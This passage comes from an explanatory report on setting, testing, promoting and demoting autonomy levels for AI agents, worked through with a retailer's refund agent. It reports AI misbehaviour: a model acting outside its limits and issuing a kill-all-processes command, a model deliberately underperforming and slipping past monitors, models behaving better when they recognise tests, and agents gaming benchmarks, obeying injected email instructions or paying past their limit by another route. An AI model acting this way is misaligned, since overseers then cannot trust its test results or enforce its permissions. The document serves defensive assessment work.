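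| Write | Cause a change that staff can reverse at some cost | Add a note to an order | Conditional |
| Send | Deliver a message that nobody can take back | Email a customer | Supervised |
| Spend | Use up money before anyone notices | Issue a refund | Supervised |
| Delete | Destroy something permanently | Remove a customer's record | Advisory |

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a day: 800 lookups, 120 notes, 50 emails and 30 refunds. If the whole agent were at Supervised, staff would approve all 1,000. With separate levels, they would approve only the 80 emails and refunds, and could spend longer on each. The retailer may want to divide spending further, into vouchers and bank transfers.

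Actions can affect one another even when each has its own level. Reading an email changes nothing by itself, but the email might contain a hidden instruction that the agent follows in any later action, such as sending a message or paying a refund. While injection resistance is weak, the retailer should therefore keep sending and spending at Supervised and let the agent read only the orders it is handling.

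Each row of the matrix covers one workflow and also records who is responsible for it, where a person can approve or reverse an action, what harm remains possible, and what would reopen the decision. The row for refunds might list the head of payments as responsible and require the clerk to see the payee, the amount and the order before approving. The remaining risk might be that a clerk believes a customer's lie about a missing parcel. Two wrong refunds in a quarter would reopen the decision, and the permission would expire on 31 March unless the head of payments renewed it.

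Teams can also redesign an action to justify a higher level. In Zeltser's example, an agent that removes phishing emails quarantines them instead of deleting them. An administrator can restore any removed by mistake, so the agent can handle routine removals alone. The retailer could hold each voucher for an hour before issuing it, though the delay would help only if someone checked the queue.

### Certificates from an outside body

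A small retailer may not have the staff to assess an agent properly. Feng and colleagues, who devised the five user roles, propose that a third party could issue an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that gives the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate with a particular set of models, prompts and tools in a particular environment. Developers would store it with the agent's other details so that other developers and agents could read it. Possible issuers include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofit organisations such as METR, which evaluates AI models, and private companies.

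A certifier would need the developer to provide a working copy of the agent, set up privately for testing, and an "autonomy case". Feng and colleagues model this on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given context. The autonomy case sets out objectives, arguments, evidence and scope to show that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case.

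It is difficult to show that an agent's level is "no higher". The test that Feng and colleagues sketch finds only the least help an agent needs, but a certifier has to find out whether the agent ever acts without the approval it is supposed to wait for. The certifier could have a user ignore the agent's requests and count how often the agent acts anyway. By the earlier calculation, 299 independent cases without such an action would put the rate below 1%. If the payment system itself blocks any refund that a clerk hasn't approved, a few checks would be enough.

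A certificate of this kind would not show that the certified level is safe. A buyer might learn that a refund agent always waits for a clerk's approval, but would still have to find out whether it obeys instructions in strangers' emails. Feng and colleagues make the related point that an agent that can earn money for itself without approval poses similar risks to one that needs only a simple approval, even though their levels differ.

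### Graduated autonomy and who decides

In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe *graduated autonomy*. As agents carry out longer chains of actions, people can no longer approve each one. They should instead make decisions at points the organisation chooses according to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. If an agent proves reliable, the organisation can relax the approval requirements, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

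In the report, the deployer, here the retailer, chooses the autonomy level and the conditions for raising or lowering it. Agent developers build the tests and the means for an agent to pause and ask a person, and third-party evaluators check the agent in realistic conditions. The report also advises developers to use performance data to decide when approval requirements can be relaxed, which overlaps with the deployer's decision. A developer that sells an agent usually gains when customers rely on it more, so the retailer should treat the developer's data as evidence and make the decision itself.

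The retailer could also make the level easier to lower than to raise. Any supervisor on shift might be able to lower it immediately, while only the head of payments could raise it, after an assessor outside the project had confirmed the evidence.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that governance frameworks and regulation lag behind the way organisations now grant and adjust autonomy. They call for more research on where these practices work in real use. Their report leaves out agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong aims. A good track record may be least informative for these agents, because they could behave well until they had more freedom.

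### What counts as enough evidence to promote

An online playbook by GitLab, which makes software development tools, recommends setting a minimum accuracy or success rate, measured over a sufficient number of cases, before expanding an agent's autonomy. It also recommends tracking how often the agent hands work back to people and whether the people who rely on it are comfortable with the current stage.

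The success rate has to measure the agent's work before anyone corrects it. Suppose the refund agent proposes a wrong refund 2% of the time and clerks catch 90% of those. About 0.2% of payments are then wrong, but the rate would rise to 2% if the retailer removed the approval step. The retailer should count every wrong proposal, including those clerks rejected, and have someone recheck a sample of approved refunds for errors the clerks missed.

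Ordinary work provides some evidence much faster than other evidence. At 30 refunds a day, the agent could complete the 299 error-free cases needed for a 1% bound in about ten days. But if it receives ten hidden instructions a month, it would take about 30 months to encounter 299 of them, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. The retailer can therefore use a track record to support a claim about routine mistakes, but it needs deliberate attack tests to assess injection resistance.

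GitLab also recommends reversing the burden of proof once an agent has cleared the threshold, so that reviewers regularly ask why its autonomy hasn't widened. That may suit the playbook's main example, a company where an agent tries to fix flaws in code and a person still does the final validation. It suits refunds less well, because it puts steady pressure on reviewers to remove the clerk. Zeltser's expiry dates have the opposite effect, since the permission lapses unless someone makes the case for keeping it.

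The choice of measures can create a similar pressure. If the retailer rewards an agent for rarely asking for help, it may promote one that guesses instead. GitLab suggests treating a rise in requests for help as a sign that the agent is stopping when it lacks the evidence to continue.

### Demotion, expiry and changes to the system

Demotion should require less evidence than promotion. Let *q* be the chance that the agent has become unsafe, *L* the monthly loss if it has and keeps its permission, and *C* the monthly cost of going back to human approval. If approval would prevent the loss, the retailer should demote the agent when

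*qL* > *C*, or *q* > *C*/*L*

Approvals cost £1,000 a month and a problem could cost £20,000, so a 5% chance of a problem is enough to justify bringing the clerk back. The retailer doesn't have to prove first that the agent is faulty.

Zeltser's example of a trigger is the removal of two legitimate messages in a quarter. A fixed count is easy to apply, but an agent's chance of reaching it depends heavily on how much work the agent does. Suppose two refund agents each get one refund in 1,000 wrong. One that issues 2,700 refunds a quarter has a 75% chance of making at least two errors, while one that issues 270 has a 3% chance. A count is a sensible reason for a review because it reflects the total harm. For automatic demotion, the retailer should also look at the error rate. Some events justify immediate action whatever the rate. Bengio and colleagues cite an AWS design that automatically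 lowers an agent's autonomy when it detects a security event.

Demotion also has to work while the agent is running. Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers put the stop and override controls outside the agent's reasoning, so it can't tamper with them. They also recommend intermediate steps, such as slowing, pausing or isolating the agent, before shutting it down. Whoever controls the environment should be able to reverse what the agent has already done. For the retailer, this means cancelling vouchers still in the queue as well as stopping new ones.

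Changes to the system can cancel evidence even if nothing has gone wrong. Zeltser reopens the decision after a significant change to the model or its version, because the agent earned its autonomy under the previous one. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a new tool or a new environment could invalidate a certificate, though a certifier might review minor changes more quickly. Suppose the refund agent has earned Conditional for emails and vouchers. The retailer's rules might then be:

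| Change | Evidence that lapses | Permission until the retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model or agent version | All test results and the track record | Sending and spending drop to Supervised |
| New tool | Ratings for every kind of action it affects | Actions with the new tool start at Advisory |
| New source of outside text | Injection tests | Sending and spending drop to Supervised |
| New payment provider | Rehearsals of undoing refunds | Spending drops to Supervised |
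| Accountable person leaves | None | No change, but a successor must review it within a month |

An agent can also change without a new release. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent which retains information between sessions may drift from the state the deployer approved. No item in the table would detect that drift, which is one reason to give every permission an expiry date. Zeltser would lower any expired permission above Supervised to Supervised until the accountable person renews it. The retailer therefore needs enough clerks to take over the approvals at short notice, or it will be tempted to renew permissions without checking the agent.

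### How OpenAI withdrew and restored access

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes why the company paused internal access to a general-purpose model that it had built to work unaided for very long periods. OpenAI had given staff limited, monitored access, but the model acted outside its limits in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests hadn't captured.

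Before letting staff use the model again, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and on 20 July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

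The sequence is sensible, particularly because access stayed limited when it resumed. The evidence for restoring access is harder to judge, because OpenAI gives no counts for the replays, tested only kinds of failure it already knew about, and assessed the severity itself. One missed action was a command to end every process on the machine that the model had permission to end, and it failed only because it timed out. A retailer restoring a permission after an incident should also test cases that the vendor didn't use to make the repair.

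OpenAI also found that steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome nobody would approve. Levels for each kind of action don't prevent this, because they apply to one action at a time. If the refund agent may issue vouchers of up to £50 on its own, it could send twenty vouchers of £45 to the same customer without breaking the limit. The retailer also needs a cap on the total and a monitor that covers the whole task.

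### When a better model is harder to monitor

A new model can be safer in most respects and still be worse on one dimension. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was significantly more robust to injected instructions. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it was flagged about half as often as Sol for more severe misaligned behaviour.

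However, Astra's *monitorability* fell, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card, which calls the drop a "substantial decrease".

OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Because OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring in most of these tests, the results are better evidence of its abilities than of its usual behavior. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary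 text.

The improvement in alignment is also hard to separate completely from the drop in monitorability. If the monitor that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, less revealing reasoning could reduce the number of flags without any change in behaviour. OpenAI responded to the overall risk by monitoring all external use of Astra with tools, and said it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

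Suppose the retailer moves its refund agent to a new model. Injection resistance rises from 1 to 3, but traceability falls from 4 to 2 because the agent's written reasoning no longer reliably explains its decisions.

| Model | Containment | Oversight | Injection resistance | Traceability | Reversibility | Mean | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | P2 |
| New | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | P2 |

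The new model fixed the weak injection resistance that had held the agent at P2, but the agent stays at P2 because its traceability rating has fallen below 3, the minimum for P3. If the assessors had retested only injection resistance and carried over the other four ratings, they would have granted P3.

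## Where levels mislead about safe autonomy

At P2, the refund agent's safety depends on how well the clerk checks the payments it proposes, but the profile reduces that clerk's attention to a single number, a 3 for oversight. Even an accurate and recent profile can mislead the people who rely on it, for several reasons that engineers discovered in drones, airliners and cars long before language models had payment tools.

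### One level for several arrangements

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended that the Department of Defense abandon autonomy levels. Its task force reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and concluded that they did little to help designers. A level describes the machine, but a mission's success depends on how the machine and its operators divide the work. A level also implies that a vehicle works in one way throughout a mission, but a drone might follow a planned route by itself while a person decides where to point its camera, and the division of work can change between take-off, the main task and landing.

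The board thought levels were especially harmful when used as a development plan. Teams built the computer functions that the next level called for and neglected the displays and tools that let operators confirm what a vehicle was doing. The resulting systems coped badly with surprises, so people had to do what the systems could not. It was not unusual for 170 people to support one drone patrol. Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 at all hours.

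Thomas Sheridan, whose ten levels of 1978 began the tradition, has since said that he never intended them as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020).

Driving levels have a similar problem. Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that people describe both Waymo's vans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles on separate tracks at Heathrow airport as level 4. The main difference between them is where each can operate, which the level number doesn't specify. Stayton and Stilgoe would rather have developers publish the conditions their vehicles can operate in than talk about autonomy. They note that numbered grades have worked better for trains, because a railway keeps most other traffic out.

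Several airlines wrote a simple hierarchy of automation levels into their policies for pilots, according to a US aviation report cited in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. The airlines dropped it after finding that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

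Most of this criticism concerns a single level for a whole machine. The retailer avoids the worst of it by keeping the full profile and setting a permission for each kind of action. But even a narrow category can hide important differences. Miller (2017) uses an automatic email filter to argue that assigning one level to the whole system, or even one to each stage of its processing, misrepresents what the system does and how it interacts with its users.

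P2 for refunds allows the agent to show the clerk either one proposed refund with the customer's email beside it or a batch of fifty refunds with a single button to approve them all. A clerk is much more likely to spot a wrong payee in the first arrangement, so the permission should specify what the clerk sees and how many refunds each approval covers.

The threshold table should also specify when each permitted level applies, since the retailer may have three clerks at noon and none at three in the morning. For example, the agent could have P2 for refunds while a clerk is on duty and P1 at other times. This takes little effort to add and addresses the board's point that the division of work changes during a mission.

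### People who approve or watch

The middle autonomy levels rely on a person to notice when the system goes wrong and step in. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested for decades whether people do this.

The best-known evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later article by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, including three of the meta-analysis's four authors, summarises the findings. When the automation did more of the work, people and machines together performed better in routine conditions, and people had a lighter workload. But when the automation failed, people performed worse and understood less of what was going on. Wickens and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

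Higher degrees of automation tended to go with better performance in routine conditions but worse performance when people had to take the task back. The average rank correlations were 0.51 and −0.34 respectively, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both are moderate, and individual experiments varied widely. The decline was most likely when a design moved from analysing information to selecting an action.

On the retailer's scale, that move happens between P1 and P2, when the agent goes from summarising complaints to proposing refunds. Zeltser places the biggest jump in authority one step later, when the agent can act without approval. The two views are compatible, since authority and attention can change at different points. But the retailer shouldn't assume that a clerk reviewing a P2 agent's proposed refunds judges them as carefully as a clerk who works them out unaided.

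In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley describes an "automation conundrum". The more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Improving a refund agent could therefore make the clerk who oversees it less likely to catch its remaining errors.

Jamieson and Skraaning dispute the evidence for this in real workplaces, objecting that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. In those four, more automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, worsened it for military staff planning drone routes, and did not change it in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested how well people took over after a failure, and it found no effect. They see little support here for using levels to predict performance in complex jobs.

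They later published an experiment with nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulation. More automated procedures did not make the operators worse at handling failures, and improved one measure of their awareness. Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, because the failure was in the plant's pressure relief system, while the automation that helped the operators kept working. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a difference, and the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. Still, Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked experiments with professionals in realistic settings, and call the question open.

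Their reply suggests that the retailer test separately whether the agent helps clerks catch a customer's lie and whether clerks catch the agent's own mistakes. An agent could easily improve the first result and worsen the second.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes conflicting results from driving research. Some studies reported a poor level of mental workload in partly automated cars, while others reported about the same workload as in manual driving.

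Wickens (2017) still defends levels in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, and argues that revised versions of the trade-off model can address some of the doubts about their use in design. Sheridan is less hopeful. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his view that designing large systems of people and machines will remain a matter "mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". The safest course for the retailer is to measure its own clerks' performance instead of inferring it from the level.

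### Approvals without attention

Shiva Varma, an analyst at the research and advisory company Gartner, gives a similar warning about AI agents. He says that approvals can degrade under time pressure or fatigue and create "a false sense of safety" (IT-Online, 2026). He adds that even an agent that only gives advice can anchor people's judgement. These are his opinions, and he gives no figures for how often people approve actions without reading them.

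People may also misunderstand their role. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users of AI agents didn't understand when they needed to take over. Others hesitated to prompt the agent because they couldn't tell how much it would do.

A better agent could lead to larger losses. Suppose, as an invented example, that the retailer handles 900 refunds a month. The old agent proposes a wrong refund 2% of the time, so clerks see about 18 a month, stay alert and catch 90% of them. The new agent proposes a wrong refund only 0.1% of the time, so clerks see about one a month and their catch rate falls to 30%. Both agents also obey one hidden instruction a month.

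| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds proposed by mistake | 18 | 0.9 |
| Share that clerks catch | 90% | 30% |
| Mistaken refunds paid | 1.8 | 0.63 |
| Attackers' refunds paid | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Monthly loss, at £40 per mistake and £2,000 per attack | £272 | £1,425 |

The new agent makes fewer mistakes, and fewer mistaken refunds get through. But the clerks were also the main defence against attackers, and that defence is now much weaker. The approval records for both agents would look almost identical, with a clerk's name beside nearly every refund.

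The retailer can measure the catch rate by planting wrong refunds among the real ones, with a block in the payment system so that none is paid out. If clerks stop all 29 of 29 planted refunds, the upper bound on their miss rate is just under 10%, provided the cases are independent and resemble real errors. As with the injection tests, requiring a perfect score would often fail good clerks, so the retailer should decide in advance how many misses would lower the oversight rating.

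Planting errors also gives clerks regular practice at finding them. But the retailer then measures how clerks behave when errors are fairly common, so it has to keep planting them for the result to remain valid.

### Meeting the wording of a level

Once a level determines what a vendor can sell, the vendor has a reason to meet the descriptor as cheaply as possible. Suppose the P2 descriptor requires an approval for every refund. A vendor could build an approval step that treats ten minutes of silence as consent. If 6 of the 30 daily refunds arrive when no clerk is on duty, the agent pays those six without anyone seeing them, and the log still shows 30 approvals.

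On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this agent is at level 6, where the action goes ahead unless a person stops it, not level 5, where it waits for approval. The vendor may not have meant to deceive anyone, since an engineer might have added the timeout because customers complained about slow refunds at night.

Other safeguards can meet a descriptor in name only:

| Descriptor | How a weak safeguard could satisfy it | Test that would expose it |
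|---|---|---|
| "A clerk approves every refund" | Silence counts as approval | Ignore 20 requests and check that no money moves |
| "The agent keeps a log of its actions" | The agent writes its own summary of what it did | Compare the log with the payment provider's records |
| "Staff can stop the agent" | The switch blocks new tasks, but payments in the queue continue | Press it while refunds are waiting, then count later payments |
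| "The team reviews incidents" | The team closes each report without changing anything | Repeat the conditions of three past incidents |

Each test checks what happens to the money or the system, so a vendor can't pass it just by adding a button or a document. Assessors can run the approval and off-switch tests in an afternoon. They should repeat them whenever the settings change, because a customer could turn on automatic approval after the assessment.

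In driving, a level can describe what a company is aiming for rather than what its car can do now. Stayton and Stilgoe report that companies call their prototypes level 4 while a safety driver sits ready to take over. If the car needs that driver to stay safe, it is level 3 at most under SAE's definitions. The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* adds that nobody seems to enforce the levels, so companies can interpret them to suit themselves. Internal rules for AI agents have the same weakness if the team that wants to deploy an agent also decides its level.

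An agent can also exploit a weak test without any help from its vendor. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Kapoor and colleagues, who found that agents often take shortcuts that raise their benchmark scores, and that evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. Kapoor and colleagues analyse the agents' logs automatically for such shortcuts. The assessors should likewise check how the agent reached some of its correct answers in the retailer's test of ordinary refunds, because an agent that found the expected amounts in a leftover test file could score perfectly without being able to apply the refund policy.

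### Agents that recognise a test

Shortcuts are one reason a test result may not carry over to real use. A more troubling reason is that the agent may recognise the test and behave differently.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models sometimes recognise when they are being evaluated. The models were less likely to misbehave when they recognised this. A low rate of misbehaviour in a test can therefore be partly due to the model recognising the test. OpenAI later found that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, so a model could also hide what it is capable of.

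A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *r* be the share of test cases that the agent recognises, *f*ₜ its failure rate on those cases, and *f*ᵤ its failure rate on the rest. The failure rate that testers observe is

*f* = *r f*ₜ + (1 − *r*) *f*ᵤ

Suppose the agent never fails when it recognises a test, so *f*ₜ is 0. If it treats real work like an unrecognised test, its failure rate in use will be

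*f*ᵤ = *f* / (1 − *r*)

With 299 independent cases and no failures, the upper bound on *f* is just under 1%. The bound on the rate in use depends on *r*:

| Share of cases the agent recognises | Upper bound on failures in use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 100% | None |

Adding more cases helps only if the agent fails to recognise some of them as tests, because clean results on cases it recognises put no bound on its behaviour in use. Assessors also rarely know *r*. They can look for signs of recognition in the agent's written reasoning, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

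This affects some dimensions more than others. A payment system's block on refunds to a new card doesn't depend on what the agent believes, so a test of it carries over well to real use. The retailer should be more cautious about a high rating for honesty about mistakes, because that depends entirely on the agent's behaviour. Naik and colleagues cite a recent audit of agent benchmarks that warns against treating safety scores as stable properties of an agent.

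Assessors can make the agent less likely to recognise a test by building cases from the retailer's own past orders, with realistic names, dates and spelling mistakes. They can also compare results on these cases and on obviously artificial ones. If the agent fails 3% of the realistic cases and none of the artificial ones, its success on the artificial cases is poor evidence of safety. Equal results are only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have recognised both sets as tests.

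The retailer can also keep measuring after the agent goes live by checking a random sample of its completed work. That doesn't remove the problem completely, because an agent could behave well until a rare opportunity to misbehave arises. A framework that allows for this possibility should base its highest permissions on limits the agent can't get around rather than on the agent's good conduct.

### A permission is not a barrier

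A permission is a decision about what an agent should do, and it limits what the agent can do only if someone enforces it outside the agent. If the retailer grants P2 but leaves the agent with a password that can release payments, only the agent's own instructions keep it at P2.

A barrier can make a large difference even when violations are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and exceeds its permission once in every 10,000. With no barrier, that is one violation every ten days. If the payment system blocks 99% of the attempts, one gets through about every 1,000 days. This assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, but an agent that keeps trying different routes after a refusal may get through much sooner.

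The long-running model that OpenAI temporarily withdrew from its staff exceeded its limits, and a designer can ask which of the retailer's five dimensions would have predicted this. Injection resistance probably wouldn't have, because OpenAI's repairs included training the model to remember its instructions over long runs, which has little to do with attackers. A traceability rating might have helped staff reconstruct what happened, but only afterwards.

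The oversight rating might have given warning if its descriptor had required a monitor that follows a whole task. OpenAI added such a monitor only after the incidents. The containment rating could have prevented some of the harm, but only if the assessors had based it on what the environment makes impossible. A level based on having a sandbox, or on a rule against the model leaving it, would have been too high.

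The retailer's profile also has no direct measure of whether the agent stays within its authorised scope when nobody is attacking it. This falls under how well the agent's aims match its operators', one of the six dimensions derived earlier from possible harms. The retailer left that dimension out of its five. Assessors can test whether the agent stays within scope by giving it ordinary tasks that it can't complete with the permissions it has. For instance, a customer is owed £80, the agent's limit is £50, and no clerk is available. The agent should report that it can't finish. It fails the test if it tries to pay the rest by another route, even though the customer is owed the money.

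Assessors should run these tests where no real payment is possible, and count failed attempts as well as successful ones. If the payment system blocks 20 attempts, the barrier worked, but the agent doesn't keep to its permission. The retailer might rate the agent 4 for containment and 1 for aims. It would then know that the agent's safety depends on one barrier, and that any change to the payment system needs a new test.

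Enforcement also has to match the permission in detail. A rule that blocks payments above £50 does not enforce P2, because P2 requires approval for every refund. For each row of the threshold table, the retailer should record which system enforces the permission and who can change that system's settings. If the agent can change those settings, the permission is not enforceable.

### Several agents and the same clerks

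Agents that are safe on their own may not be safe together. The Defense Science Board warned that giving more autonomy to individual parts of an operation makes coordination between them more important. A profile for one agent doesn't record how that agent depends on others.

Suppose the refund agent is rated level 3 for injection resistance because it takes the payee and amount from the order database before it opens any email. The retailer then adds a complaints agent that reads customers' emails and updates the order records. Text from a stranger can now reach the database, and the refund agent will treat it as the retailer's own data. The refund agent has lost the protection that justified level 3, even though nobody has changed it and each agent might still pass its own tests.

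To prevent this, the retailer should trace where each piece of data came from. It should treat anything another agent wrote after reading outside text as outside text too. Whenever the retailer adds an agent that can write to a shared database, it should also retest every agent that reads from that database.

Agents can also compete for the same human attention. The refund agent submits 80 emails and refunds a day for approval. A clerk who spends an eight-hour shift on nothing else has six minutes for each. If the same clerk also handles requests from four similar agents, the time falls to 72 seconds per request. The assessors may have given all five agents a 3 for oversight assuming that the clerk had six minutes.

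The retailer can fix this by treating the clerk's time as limited and shared among all the agents. Each new agent would need either its own approvers or a test showing that the existing ones still catch planted errors under the combined load. Spending limits also need to cover all the agents together. Five agents with a daily limit of £1,000 each can pay out £5,000 a day, and if they all run on the same model, an email that tricks one may trick them all.

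Assessing every combination of agents would be impractical, since ten agents make 45 pairs, plus larger groups. Most pairs don't interact, so the retailer can list the databases, approvers, accounts and messages that agents share, then test together the agents that share each one. The list would miss connections that nobody knows about, so the monitoring should also look for unexpected messages between agents and unusual totals across them.

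### Levels that age

A descriptor can become weaker even if its wording stays the same. Suppose P3 requires a person to review the agent's work at the end of each task. The longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in about three months. If the refund agent's tasks grew as fast, each review would cover nearly twice as much unsupervised work after three months, and an early mistake would have longer to spread.

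A fixed failure rate can also become unacceptable as attacks increase. If an agent obeys 1% of hidden instructions and receives ten a month, the retailer can expect about one wrongful payment every ten months. If attackers automate their emails and send 500 a month, it can expect about five a month, even though the agent's level is unchanged. The retailer can allow for this by setting a limit on the expected monthly loss and recalculating the failure rate it needs as the number of attacks grows.

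Test cases also become less useful over time, because developers train on published ones and attackers invent new methods. Updating the cases each year helps, but a level 3 from 2026 may then mean something different from a level 3 from 2027. Assessors can measure the change by keeping a few old agents and running them on the new cases. If an agent that had no failures on the 2026 set fails 12 of 299 cases on the 2027 set, the new test is harder. The retailer should then record the test year beside each level and retest the agents whose permissions depend on the older test.

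This only works if the old agents still run as they did. Naik and colleagues mention that providers sometimes change a model without announcing it, so an old agent that a retailer reaches through an online service may no longer be the same system. An agent is a better reference if the retailer holds its model files.

Sometimes the scale needs revising as well as the tests. SAE has kept much the same structure for its driving levels since 2014, but Stayton and Stilgoe note that revisions in 2016 and 2018 tripled the document's length as SAE dealt with unclear cases. In the 2018 edition, SAE also explained that the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", so a higher number doesn't imply greater merit or technical sophistication. Stayton and Stilgoe doubt that this explanation can stop people from naturally reading the numbers as a ranking.

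The retailer may also need to review its scales. If every agent on the market reaches level 4 for containment, that rating no longer helps the retailer choose between them. Adding a level 5 is worthwhile only if some use needs stronger containment. If level 4 is enough for refunds, the retailer can leave the scale alone and have the assessors focus on a dimension where agents still fall short.
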